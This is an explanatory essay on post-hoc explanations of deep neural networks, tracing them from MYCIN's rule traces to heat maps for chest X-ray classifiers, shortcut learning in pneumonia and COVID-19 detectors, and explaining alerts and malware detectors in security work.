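# Post-hoc explanation of deep neural networks in medicine, security and driving

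## What a post-hoc explanation is

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a computer model's behaviour, usually of one output, that a separate procedure produces after the model has been trained. It can be a picture, a list of numbers, a few rules or a sentence. Most work on these explanations concerns deep neural networks, whose internal computation is too large for a person to follow. These networks are now used to read medical scans, detect malicious software and help drive cars.

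A typical case is the chest X-ray classifier in *CheXNet* (Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues, 2017), a 121-layer network trained on 98,637 frontal chest X-rays. For each new X-ray, the network outputs a probability of pneumonia, and a further calculation produces a heat map that the software lays over the image. On 420 test images, the network scored 0.435 on F1, a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms, while four radiologists averaged 0.387. A doctor who sees a high probability and a highlighted patch over the lower left lung might reasonably ask what the heat map adds to the probability.

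The network's last convolutional layer turns the image into a stack of small grids, or feature maps, each of which records how strongly a learned pattern appears in each part of the image. In its final step, the network gives each feature map *f*ₖ a weight *w*ₖ. The heat map is the weighted sum *M* = Σₖ *w*ₖ*f*ₖ, enlarged to the size of the X-ray. In this type of network, the average of *M* over all its cells, plus a constant, equals the score before the network converts it to a probability. The map therefore accounts exactly for the last step, but it leaves out the many layers before it. The map is also coarse, because the network shrinks an image of 224 by 224 pixels to a grid of seven by seven. On a standard adult film, each cell spans five or six centimetres.

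The doctor then learns roughly where the evidence lay, but not what it was. Agarwal, Rau and colleagues (2025), in *Deep learning for pediatric chest x-ray diagnosis*, ran a commercial tool for adults on the X-rays of 958 children. The tool gives a map and a score from 0 to 100 for each of ten findings, which do not include rib tumours. One ten-year-old had a history of Ewing sarcoma, a bone cancer, in the first right rib. The tool marked the affected area with a score of 73 and labelled it consolidation, fibrosis and nodule. The location was useful, but a doctor who took it as support for the labels would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

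Some doctors read more than a location into these maps. For *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong (2026) interviewed 11 radiologists and 10 AI experts in Thailand about chest X-ray software. One radiologist said that the heat map was reassuring "because I can see what it saw". Another wanted the system to explain how it reached its answer, which suggests that the map had not done so. An AI expert warned that a high confidence score does not guarantee that the map points to the correct place. The interviews show that experienced users interpret the maps quite differently. They cannot show how common each interpretation is, because they covered only 21 people and used no shared example on the screen.

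### How a deep network computes a score

A deep network is a chain of layers, each made up of many small units. A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function. The most common function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero: ReLU(*z*) = max(0, *z*). The outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. The last layer produces the output score, which CheXNet converts into a probability between 0 and 1 with one more function. During training, software rather than a person sets the weights, adjusting them little by little so that the scores fit the labels in the training data.

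Many explanation methods use the gradient of the score, which lists, for each input, the rate at which the score changes when that input changes slightly and the others stay fixed. If a pixel has a gradient of 0.2, raising its brightness by 0.01 raises the score by about 0.002. A ReLU unit whose sum is well below zero outputs zero even when its inputs change slightly, so it contributes nothing to the gradient at that point.

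Anyone with access to a model's file can print out its weights. Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, observe that this would not help a doctor, because diagnostic models often contain millions of weights, far more than human short-term memory can hold. A weight also has no fixed effect on the model's score. ReLU units switch on for some images and off for others, so the same weight can matter a great deal for one patient and not at all for another.

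The units also rarely correspond to anything a doctor could name. *Insights on Galaxy Evolution from Interpretable Sparse Feature Networks* (2025), an astronomy paper, explains why. One concept, such as a three-armed spiral galaxy, can be spread over many units (superposition), and one unit can respond to several unrelated concepts (polysemanticity). *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025) measured polysemanticity in two stages of a widely used image network and found more in the one closer to the output. According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), researchers who study the internal mechanisms of networks have therefore largely moved from single units to patterns across many units.

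### Explanation after the fact and interpretability by design

Instead of explaining such a network, one can build an interpretable-by-design model, which is simple or structured enough that its own computation serves as the explanation. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) includes a demanding test for this called simulatability, which a model passes if a person can reasonably inspect all of it at once and calculate its output for a given input. A decision tree with four yes-or-no questions passes, while CheXNet falls far short. The expert systems of the 1970s are closer to the tree, since their traces listed the rules that the program had applied.

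*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) makes the same distinction: transparency concerns how the model works, and post-hoc explanation concerns "what else can the model tell me?" The paper adds that the division is not absolute, and some hospital software is hard to place on either side. The tuberculosis detector in *AI-Powered Chest X-Ray for Diagnosing Pulmonary Tuberculosis* splits into two branches after its shared layers. One branch draws a heat map of lesions, and the other pools the same features. The network produces the map itself, without a later procedure, but it is not interpretable by design, because its shared layers are as hard to follow as CheXNet's. On the screen, its map could look much like a post-hoc one. Ras, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Deep Learning*, note that practitioners can interpret a heat map differently, especially when they do not know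 the method that produced it.

There is less agreement on what counts as an explanation. Ras and colleagues accept any information that helps a user to understand and communicate why a model decides as it does. This definition is broad and does not explicitly require accuracy. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, used a language model to survey 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. Only 11% contained any formal definition of what the explanations were meant to achieve. The language model's answers matched the researchers' own in 88% of a sample of 25, so the figure is approximate, but even with a modest error, such definitions would still be uncommon.

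Two distinctions are fairly settled. A local explanation concerns one output, as CheXNet's heat map does for one X-ray. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour over all inputs, for instance with a curve that shows how the average predicted risk rises with a patient's age. The second distinction is between model-specific methods, which work only on certain kinds of model, and model-agnostic methods, which need only the ability to feed in inputs and record outputs. CheXNet's map is model-specific because the calculation needs the feature maps and the final weights. Hatherley and colleagues class saliency maps in general as model-specific, which seems too broad, because one can also make a map for any image classifier by covering patches of the image in turn and noting how far the score falls.

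Post-hoc explanations take a few common forms. An attribution assigns each input feature a number for how much it contributed to the output. A saliency map is an attribution over the pixels or regions of an image, drawn as a heat map. A surrogate model is a simple model that approximates the complex one, either for all inputs or only for those near a particular input. A counterfactual is a slightly changed version of an input for which the model gives a different output, such as an X-ray with just enough cloudiness removed to bring the probability of pneumonia below the threshold.

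Attribution has the most exact definition. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, treat the network as a function *F* that turns *n* input numbers into a score between 0 and 1. Given an input *x* and a second input *x*′, an attribution is a vector (*c*₁, …, *c*ₙ) in which *c*ᵢ is the contribution of *x*ᵢ to the score *F*(*x*). The second input, called the baseline, represents the absence of the features. It is based on how people ordinarily blame a cause, by comparing what happened with what would have happened without it. For photographs of objects, Sundararajan and colleagues use a black image as the baseline. Choosing a baseline for X-rays needs more thought, because air appears black on an X-ray and an all-black film does not show a healthy chest. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation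 Differences*, suggest that the user ask "what am I interested in measuring differences against?"

### Faithfulness, plausibility and high stakes

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation represents what the model does. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to a person. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) illustrates the difference with a text generator that learns from explanations written by people and then explains each of a model's decisions. Its explanations may be very persuasive because people wrote the examples, but nothing in the training ties them to the model's computation. The paper calls conflating the two properties dangerous, and suggests that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when the explanation has legal consequences.

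The radiology review *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026) describes how an explanation can be faithful without being plausible, or the reverse. Suppose a model has learned a shortcut, such as a scanner artefact, that predicts the label in the training data but is irrelevant to the real task. A map that highlights the artefact is faithful but implausible, and that combination makes it valuable. A map can also be plausible but unfaithful if it highlights the lesion when the model made little use of the lesion. The review considers this case more worrying because nobody can distinguish such a map from a faithful one by looking at it.

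A sample image in *CheXNet* shows a patient with a right-sided pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) and a chest tube, the drain that treats it. According to the caption, the model detected the abnormal lung. But the radiology review reports that other pneumothorax models have relied on the drains, which are inserted only after diagnosis. A drain normally enters the chest on the side of the collapse, so on a grid of five-centimetre cells, a warm region there could reflect either the lung or the drain. The map may be perfectly faithful and still not show which one the model used. Moshkovitz and colleagues argue more generally that faithfulness is usually necessary but never sufficient, because a correct explanation can be too coarse to be useful.

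How much this matters depends on the decision. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) contrasts low-stakes uses, such as online advertising and handwriting recognition, with high-stakes ones, where a single false positive or false negative could be too many. In advertising, good average performance is enough. In the study by Agarwal and colleagues, the adult tool caught 175 of the 200 children with a relevant finding and raised a false alarm for 134 of the other 758. Those are respectable figures for a tool used outside its approved age range, but a doctor cannot tell from them whether a particular child is one of the 25 the tool missed. A security analyst with a quarantined file, or an engineer with a car that braked for no visible reason, is in a similar position. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Rudin concludes that people should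 use interpretable models for such decisions. Hatherley and colleagues reply that post-hoc explanations can still help clinicians, even if they only approximate what the model does.

### The two-finding alarm

It would be natural to suppose that the whole problem comes from size, and that with a small enough network the right explanation would be obvious. A very small network shows otherwise. Suppose that an alarm scores a patient from the strengths of two findings, *a* for cloudiness in the lung and *b* for fluid around it, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The alarm adds the two strengths and stops at 1:

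*f*(*a*, *b*) = min(1, *a* + *b*) = 1 − ReLU(1 − *a* − *b*)

The right-hand form is a network with a single hidden unit. The unit subtracts both findings from 1 and applies the ReLU, and the network outputs 1 minus the result. Shrikumar and colleagues use such a two-input network to illustrate saturation, the state in which more evidence no longer raises the score. Sundararajan and colleagues use a one-input version.

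The patient whose score we want to explain has *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.5. The hidden unit receives 1 − 1 − 0.5 = −0.5, the ReLU turns this into 0, and the alarm's score is 1. The baseline is (0, 0), a patient with neither finding. For the baseline, the hidden unit receives 1, the ReLU leaves it unchanged, and the score is 0. The patient's score is therefore 1 higher than the baseline score, and an attribution has to divide that difference between the two findings.

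Cloudiness alone would have brought the score to 1, which is a reason to give it all the credit. But fluid was also present and alone would have brought the score to 0.5, so it seems wrong to give it none. The network is simulatable in the strict sense, and a reader can check every step in a few seconds, but the arithmetic gives no reason to prefer either answer. Sundararajan and colleagues describe the same difficulty with a related function, the smaller of two inputs, at the values 1 and 3. One reasonable rule gives all the credit to the first input and another gives half to each, and they write that "it seems somewhat subjective to prefer one result over the other".

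## Rule traces in the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s

An expert system is a program that applies rules from human specialists to problems in one narrow field. Because people wrote the rules, the program could print the ones it had used in near-English. This printout is called a rule trace. The best-known early example is MYCIN, which Stanford researchers developed in the 1970s to advise doctors on bacterial infections and drugs to treat them. Bruce Buchanan and Edward Shortliffe's 1984 book *Rule-Based Expert Systems* collects the project's papers and covers the program and the problems its developers found in its explanations.

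### How MYCIN reached a conclusion

MYCIN had 200 rules in 1975 and almost 500 by 1978. Shortliffe gives a typical rule in *Details of the Consultation System*. If an organism is gram-positive (the result of a standard staining test), is spherical and grows in chains, there is "suggestive evidence (.7)" that it is a streptococcus.

The program worked backwards from a goal, a method called backward chaining. Its first goal in a consultation was to establish whether the patient had an organism that required treatment. One rule stated that organisms associated with significant disease require treatment, so the program next had to establish whether the organism was significant. Another rule stated that an organism from a normally sterile part of the body is probably significant, so the program needed the source of the sample. The program asked the doctor for this because no rule could supply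 it. Most questions arose this way, as the program checked whether a rule applied. For laboratory results, the program asked the doctor first and used its rules only if the doctor did not know.

Medical evidence is rarely conclusive, so MYCIN attached a certainty factor to every fact and rule. This number ranged from −1, for a statement that the evidence had disproved, to 1, for a statement that was definitely true. The specialist who supplied a rule chose its certainty factor. MYCIN gave a doctor's answer a factor of 1 unless the doctor typed a different figure.

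The program calculated the certainty of a rule's conclusion by multiplying the lowest certainty among the rule's conditions by the rule's certainty factor. Suppose an organism is gram-negative with certainty 1, rod-shaped with certainty 0.8 and aerobic (it grows in oxygen) with certainty 0.6. A rule with a factor of 0.8 that requires all three conditions gives its conclusion a certainty of 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. If any of the three certainties had been 0.2 or lower, the program would not have applied the rule.

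Several rules could support the same conclusion. If the certainty so far was *X* and a new rule contributed *Y*, both positive, the program replaced *X* with

*Z* = *X* + *Y*(1 − *X*)

The new rule closes a fraction *Y* of the gap between *X* and full certainty. A second rule worth 0.5 would raise 0.48 to 0.48 + 0.5 × 0.52 = 0.74. The order of the two rules makes no difference, because the formula equals *X* + *Y* − *XY*. Shortliffe presents certainty factors as an alternative to conditional probabilities. Doctors entered them as whole numbers from −10 to 10, partly to discourage people from reading them as probabilities.

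### WHY and HOW

During a consultation, the doctor could type WHY or HOW instead of an answer. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces part of a session about an organism from a patient's blood. Question 15 asked whether the patient had acquired the infection in hospital. When the user typed WHY, the program printed the rule it was trying to apply. Three of the conditions already held: the organism was gram-negative, rod-shaped and facultative (able to grow with or without oxygen). If the patient had also caught the infection outside hospital, the rule would give strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that the organism belonged to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes many gut bacteria. When the user typed WHY again, the program moved up one goal. It needed the family to determine the organism's identity, and it printed the rule that connected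 the two.

HOW moved down the chain instead. The printout numbered each condition, so the user could type HOW 1.3 to find out where "facultative" had come from. The program then cited Rule 27, which had given a certainty of 0.8 to facultative and 0.2 to anaerobic (able to grow only without oxygen). When the user typed HOW 1.1 to find out about the stain, the program printed "You said so" with the number of the question the user had answered. By repeating HOW, a doctor could trace any conclusion back to the answers the program had started from.

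These commands required fairly little extra software. MYCIN's developers built the rules from a library of 60 standard components, each with an English template, so the program could translate any rule into English. As it ran, it also stored a tree of its goals, the rules it had tried for each goal, and why any of them had failed. Doctors could use the same tree to ask about conclusions MYCIN had not reached. When a user asked why it had ruled out streptococcus, the program found the one rule that could have led to that conclusion and reported that the rule's second condition, a spherical shape, was false for this organism.

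A rule trace of this kind is faithful almost by construction, because the program prints the same rules that it runs. However, Scott and colleagues' explanation software did not read the code that decided which rules to try. Programmers wrote what they knew of that code into the explanation routines, so a later change to the code could have made the explanations wrong. A trace of rules also could not cover how MYCIN chose among possible drugs, because at first it did this with ordinary program code.

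### The two-finding alarm as two rules

Two rules can easily imitate the two-finding alarm, whose score is min(1, *a* + *b*). One rule is that a patient with cloudiness in the lung needs attention, and the other is that a patient with fluid around the lung does. Both rules have a certainty factor of 1, and the strength of each finding is used as its certainty. For the patient with *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.5, the cloudiness rule contributes 1 and the fluid rule contributes 0.5. Their combined certainty is 1 + 0.5(1 − 1) = 1, the same as the network's score.

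The network and the rules do not match for every patient. If both findings have a strength of 0.5, the network's score is 1, but the rules give 0.5 + 0.5(1 − 0.5) = 0.75. If we ignore the cut-off at 0.2, the two formulas agree only when at least one finding is exactly 0 or 1. A trace that describes the rules accurately would therefore describe the network only roughly.

Suppose that the program tries the fluid rule first. In MYCIN's wording, with CF for certainty factor, HOW would print something like this:

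> The following were used:
> RULE001 indicated there is suggestive evidence (.5) that the patient needs attention
> RULE002 indicated it is definite (1) that the patient needs attention
> Since this gave a cumulative CF of (1), it has been established that the patient needs attention

If the program tries the cloudiness rule first, the conclusion is certain at once. Scott and colleagues show a case in which MYCIN never applied a rule because the answer was already certain, so here HOW might list only the cloudiness rule, and the doctor would see nothing about the fluid. Both printouts would accurately record what the program did, but they would give quite different impressions of how much the fluid mattered. Clancey explains in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* that MYCIN tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, which depended only on when people had entered them, so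 the order of entry could affect how important each finding seemed.

### How much physicians wanted explanations

MYCIN's developers believed that doctors would not accept advice from a program that could not explain itself. Teach and Shortliffe tested this belief in *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes* (1981) by asking 146 physicians to rate 15 statements about what a computer consultant should be able to do, on a scale from −2 (unimportant) to 2 (important). The ability to explain its decisions came first, with a mean of 1.42, followed by portability and flexibility, with 1.14. The physicians gave negative ratings to the demands that a system never make an error in treatment planning (−0.25) and never make an incorrect diagnosis (−0.45).

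The sample was not typical of the profession. Of the 146 physicians, 85 had signed up for a course at Stanford on medical computing. The other 61 came from a random sample of Stanford faculty and affiliated local physicians, of whom 41% replied. It is also easy to agree that a program should explain itself. Still, these physicians did not agree with everything, and the ratings for explanation varied less than those for any other demand, so its first place probably reflects a real preference.

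Teach and Shortliffe went further and concluded that physicians would reject a system that gave dogmatic advice, even if its diagnoses were impressive. That is harder to accept, because the survey measured what physicians said they wanted, before most of them had any experience of such explanations, and nobody in the study used or rejected a system.

### What the rules left out

In an article first published in 1983, Clancey describes GUIDON, a tutoring program that used MYCIN's rules to teach medical students. He had expected MYCIN's existing rule traces to be enough of an explanation for students, and was surprised by how little they offered.

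One of his examples is a rule against prescribing tetracycline, an antibiotic, to children under eight. MYCIN could print this rule but could not give the reason for it, which is that the drug settles in growing bones and permanently discolours the teeth. A doctor who knows this can see when to break the rule, since discoloured teeth are the lesser harm if the infection might kill the child. The trace alone is not enough to make that judgement, because it doesn't show what harm the rule prevents.

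When Clancey and his colleagues asked physicians for the reasons behind rules they believed and followed, the physicians very often could not give them, or answered slowly and tentatively. The intermediate steps in the reasoning are the same for every patient, so an experienced doctor does not need to go through them. MYCIN's rules were therefore a reasonable record of how specialists worked, but they left out much of the justification for those methods.

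The rules also mixed medical knowledge with conditions that only controlled which questions the program asked. One rule linked alcoholism to certain causes of meningitis but applied only to patients over 17, so that the program would not ask whether a small child was an alcoholic. A trace showed this age condition in the same way as the medical ones. The trace also did not explain strategy, such as why the program established that the patient had meningitis before it asked what type of meningitis it was. The rule's author had put the conditions in that order but had not recorded the reason.

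Clancey tried two remedies. The first was NEOMYCIN, a new version of MYCIN that separated strategy from medical facts. Under one of its strategic rules, the program pursued any unusual causes of a disease. For bacterial meningitis, it used the label "unusual causes" to look up the relevant bacteria and chose its next question accordingly. Because the strategy had its own explicit rules, the program could print them when a student asked about the overall plan.

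Clancey's other remedy was a small program that explained 40 of MYCIN's rules about bacterial meningitis by relating them to the usual course of an infection: an organism enters the body, travels to a site, multiplies and causes symptoms. For the alcoholism rule, it explained that drinking can let organisms from the mouth and throat into the lungs, and that it weakens the patient's defences. This explanation was medically sound but no longer a record of what MYCIN had done, since MYCIN had not worked through these steps to reach its conclusion. Clancey thought that it should not have to, because doctors often cannot confirm the steps directly and tend to infer them from the diagnosis.

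Clancey also saw that an explanation can be useful without being true. Teachers had long told medical students that bacteria eat glucose, which helped the students remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis. Research had since discredited this account, but he still considered it a useful memory aid. Its inaccuracy may be harmless for a student who needs to recall the rule, but it would be more serious for a doctor deciding whether the rule applies to an unusual patient.

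### Keeping the reasons, or rebuilding them

Swartout (1983), in *XPLAIN*, attributed the missing reasons to the way people write programs. The programmer thinks about why the steps make sense while writing the code, but the program can run correctly without any record of those reasons, just as a cook can follow a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for.

In informal trials in 1979, Swartout had medical students and fellows use a program that advised on doses of digitalis, a heart drug, and he answered their questions himself. One user asked why the program recommended temporarily reducing the dose. Swartout replied that the patient was about to have surgery, which can make people more sensitive to the drug. A trace could have shown that the program lowered the dose before surgery, but not the medical reason. In *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, an earlier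 account of the work, Swartout writes that existing systems typically had to use prepared text for such justifications. Prepared text may no longer be correct after someone changes the code.

His own system, XPLAIN, kept the reasons by writing the advisory program itself. It started from abstract goals and drew on a domain model, which contained facts such as causes and effects, and on domain principles, which contained methods for acting on those facts. Digitalis, for example, makes other parts of the heart more likely to take over from its natural pacemaker, which can be dangerous, and low potassium in the blood has the same effect. A principle about drug sensitivity could turn these facts into an instruction to check the patient's potassium and reduce the dose if it was low. XPLAIN recorded each such step as it wrote the program, so it could later give the shared effect on the heart as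 the reason for the lower dose.

Swartout rebuilt major parts of the digitalis program in this way. The justifications were closely tied to the code because the software had used the same knowledge to produce both. They did not cover every question users had asked in the trials. One user was unsure whether "stable" kidney function included poor but unchanging function, and XPLAIN could not clear up that kind of misunderstanding.

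Wick and Thompson (1992), in *Reconstructive expert system explanation*, moved further from the trace. They argued that existing explanations suited the engineers who maintained a system better than the people who used it, because they were little more than lists of detailed steps. In their approach, a separate problem-solving process constructs the explanation and can reach the conclusion by a different route from the system's. This was an early post-hoc method, although it explained hand-written programs rather than trained models. Its explanations could be clearer than MYCIN's, but without the guarantee that came from printing the rules themselves, they could be plausible without being faithful.

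By the 1990s, designers could offer users a trace of the rules, a justification of those rules or an account of the strategy. Richard Ye and Paul Johnson compared all three in *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice* (1995). Twenty practising auditors evaluated the conclusions of a simulated auditing expert system. Explanations made the conclusions more acceptable to them, and justifications changed their attitudes the most. This fits the complaints of Clancey and Swartout, who had both found that users wanted the reasons behind a rule. But the experiment was small, and it measured acceptance, which is helpful only if the advice is good.

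### Why learned models replaced them

MYCIN never entered routine clinical use, and expert systems in general gave way to models that learn from data. A major reason was the labour of writing and maintaining rules. Clancey reports that untangling MYCIN's rules for NEOMYCIN took many hours with the original authors. A single rule about protein in the spinal fluid divided the measurement into five ranges, each with its own certainty factors for several types of meningitis. He noted that a physician new to the project would need this rule explained before daring to change it.

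Rules also failed in situations the people who wrote them had not foreseen. Clancey recalls an outbreak of a rare fungal meningitis in the San Francisco Bay Area. People normally caught the fungus by travelling to the San Joaquin Valley, but unusual winds had carried it to these patients, who had not been there. A specialist who understood how the disease spreads could work this out, but MYCIN could only apply its rules. Learned models can also fail on unfamiliar cases, but developers can retrain them on new examples without finding and rewriting the rules responsible.

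Images posed a more basic difficulty. MYCIN relied on a person to look through the microscope and type in that the organism was a rod. To read an X-ray directly, an expert system would need rules that lead from the brightness of individual pixels to a finding such as cloudiness, and radiologists cannot state how they make that step. A deep network such as CheXNet learns from labelled X-rays instead, but it has no named conditions or numbered rules for a HOW command to print.

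## Why explanation became a priority in medicine, security and driving

In 2012, a deep network won ImageNet, the leading contest in image recognition. Its top five predictions missed the correct label for about 15% of the photographs, compared with 26% for the runner-up, which relied on hand-designed features. Developers soon applied deep networks to scans, program files and road scenes. The networks were more accurate but harder to interpret. Hospitals could no longer check what a model had learned before using it on patients. Security analysts received alarms without reasons, and engineers lost the intermediate results that could show why a car had swerved or braked.

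### The asthma rule

The best-known medical case predates deep learning. In the 1990s, a US project tested whether models could identify pneumonia patients who would be safe at home. For *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) used the records of 14,199 patients from 78 hospitals. Each record listed 46 findings, such as age, heart rate and whether the patient had asthma. They trained eight kinds of model on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352. The models included a neural network, a program that learned rules, and logistic regression, which multiplies each finding by a fixed weight and turns the total into a probability. Among the 30% or so of patients each model rated most likely to survive, fewer than 1.5% had died.

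*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that, on one of the project's datasets, the rule learner had learned the rule that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients. But a hospital that used this rule to decide whom to admit might have sent home the people who most needed that care.

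The researchers inferred that the neural network must have learned the rule too, although nobody had seen it there. They knew several ways to fix this problem, such as removing asthma from the inputs, but they worried that the network might have learned similar patterns that nobody had noticed. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia might also receive aggressive treatment and so appear to be at low risk.

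The project therefore chose logistic regression to use on patients. The logistic regression model had also learned the asthma pattern, but its developers could see the weight on asthma and change it. How much accuracy this lost depended on the data. Caruana and colleagues measure accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk score to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. On one dataset, the network scored much higher than logistic regression, 0.86 against 0.77. On the 14,199 patients, the gap was only about 0.02.

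Caruana and colleagues then returned to those patients with a newer interpretable-by-design model. It adds up values from a curve for each finding and a heat map for each of a few pairs of findings. Its AUC was 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression. The asthma pattern appeared again, and chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk. The researchers suspected that earlier and more aggressive care was the reason, but they could not confirm it from the records. A doctor can redraw any of these curves, but the new values have to come from medical judgement, because the data do not show how the same patients would have fared at home.

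The project needed a global explanation before anyone used the model on a patient. A local explanation could have exposed the asthma rule only if someone had thought to check the model's prediction for an asthmatic patient.

### Shortcuts in chest X-rays

When the training data are images, even someone who examines them carefully may not know what to look for. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) rebuilt CheXNet and trained it on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. The model's AUC fell from 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two places to 0.815 on X-rays from a hospital network in Indiana.

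Part of the reason was that 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays had the pneumonia label, compared with only 1.2% of those from NIH, so a model could do well just by recognising the hospital. Zech and colleagues found that ranking the X-rays by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. They also trained a network that correctly identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from each site.

To test whether the pneumonia model used this, they built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, that differed only in where the pneumonia cases came from. When 5% of the patients from each hospital had pneumonia, the AUC was 0.739 on new X-rays from those hospitals and 0.732 on X-rays from Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on new X-rays from those two hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases,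 so its figures are imprecise, but the model did significantly worse there in all four unequal designs. This is good evidence that the model relied more on the hospital when the hospital was a better predictor of pneumonia.

Heat maps showed that the network that identified the hospital had learned to detect the metal token technicians place on the patient to mark left or right. It could also do this from other parts of the image. In a sample of 100 NIH X-rays, an average of about 36 of the 49 cells in the network's grid were each enough to identify NIH with at least 95% certainty. Differences in scanners or image processing probably left traces across the whole picture. A highlighted area over the lungs is therefore weak evidence that a model relied on signs of disease, since that part of the image may also reveal the hospital.

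The COVID-19 pandemic produced a more extreme case. Many developers had trained detectors on positive X-rays from one source and negative X-rays from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the diagnosis perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained a model this way, using 408 positive X-rays from a public collection of images gathered from scientific papers and websites, and 112,120 negative ones from NIH. The model lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from Spanish hospitals. Simpler models did no better, and the gap remained when the researchers counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of the disease.

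Saliency maps for this model sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also the left-right markers, arrows that someone had drawn on the images, and the edges of the picture. To test whether the markers affected the model's estimates, DeGrave and colleagues swapped them between a positive and a negative X-ray. The estimate fell for the positive X-ray and rose for the negative one. Swapping random patches of the same size had a significantly smaller effect. This experiment is more convincing than the maps because the researchers changed the suspected cause and measured the result.

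DeGrave and colleagues argue that testing a model on outside data is not a substitute for explaining it, because some shortcuts also work on that data. Their networks could detect a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both the training and the outside data. If men tested positive more often in both, a model could use sex to score well on both without detecting the disease.

How common such shortcuts are depends on who assembled the data. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes models built to detect particular clues in COVID-19 X-ray collections. The models detected differences in sharpness and contrast in a set compiled by computer scientists, but none in three sets curated by medical professionals. This is encouraging, but the models could detect only the shortcuts they were designed to find. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control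 of Chest Radiographs* cites a review from a year into the pandemic that found a lack of clinically viable models, and names shortcuts as a major reason.

In these cases, the people who could have used an explanation were the developers and the hospitals deciding whether to install a model. A radiologist who sees one X-ray at a time is unlikely to notice that the software favours a certain hospital. The radiologist makes a narrower decision later, about whether to accept the software's output for a particular patient.

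### Too many alarms

Security analysts need explanations many times a day. They work in a security operations centre, the team that watches an organisation's computers for attacks. The team's software flags suspicious files, log-ins and network traffic, and the analysts decide which alerts to investigate. According to *Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2026), there are consistently more alerts than analysts can handle.

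Most of the excess false alarms occur because attacks are rare. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a detector that catches 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm for 1% of harmless events. If there are 100 harmless events for every attack, the detector produces 100 false alarms for every 99 real ones. If there are 10,000, it produces about 100 false alarms for each real one. Pneumonia is far more common among chest X-rays than attacks are among network events, so a hospital can tolerate an error rate that would overwhelm a security team.

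A false alarm wastes an analyst's time, and a long run of them can hide a real attack. *CORTEX* (2025) gives the example of the breach at the US retailer Target, where security products raised alerts that were lost among many others. In *99% False Positives* (2022), Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic conclude from the views of working analysts that tools should produce interpretable and meaningful alarms, so that people can react promptly. Knowing which log entry or part of a file caused an alert would show an analyst where to start checking.

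*Constraint-Aware Evaluation* treats opacity as a limit on which detectors a team can use, because analysts cannot question an opaque score and auditors cannot review it. This claim is too strong if a post-hoc method can supply usable reasons, but opacity may still make the detector with the best benchmark score a poor choice.

Human analysts do not always meet this standard. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed 12 employees of a working security centre real alarms from their own systems. The employees correctly separated true from false alarms in 83% of cases but could rarely justify their decisions correctly. Twelve people in one centre are too few to establish a general rate, but the result resembles Clancey's experience with physicians who followed sound rules without being able to say why. It suggests that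 a useful explanation might have to supply reasons the analyst does not already have.

The developers of a detector have a separate need, similar to that of the pneumonia project: they need to know whether their model relies on artefacts, the security equivalent of the metal token. Arp and colleagues examined 30 papers on machine learning from leading security conferences and found at least three methodological flaws in each. Reliance on artefacts was one of the flaws they looked for, but they often could not tell whether a paper had it when the paper made no attempt to explain its model's decisions. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) still recommends their list of flaws to researchers designing an experiment.

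Such an artefact arises easily in Android malware detection, because researchers often collect harmless apps from Google's official store and malicious ones from Chinese app markets. Arp and colleagues trained two detectors on 10,000 harmless apps from Google's store and 1,000 malicious apps from Chinese markets, then repeated the experiment with malicious apps from Google's store. The share of malicious apps caught fell from 96% to 85% for the first detector and from 88% to 73% for the second. The detectors had partly learned to recognise which store an app came from, and one of the five strongest signs that an app was harmless was the web address play.google.com.

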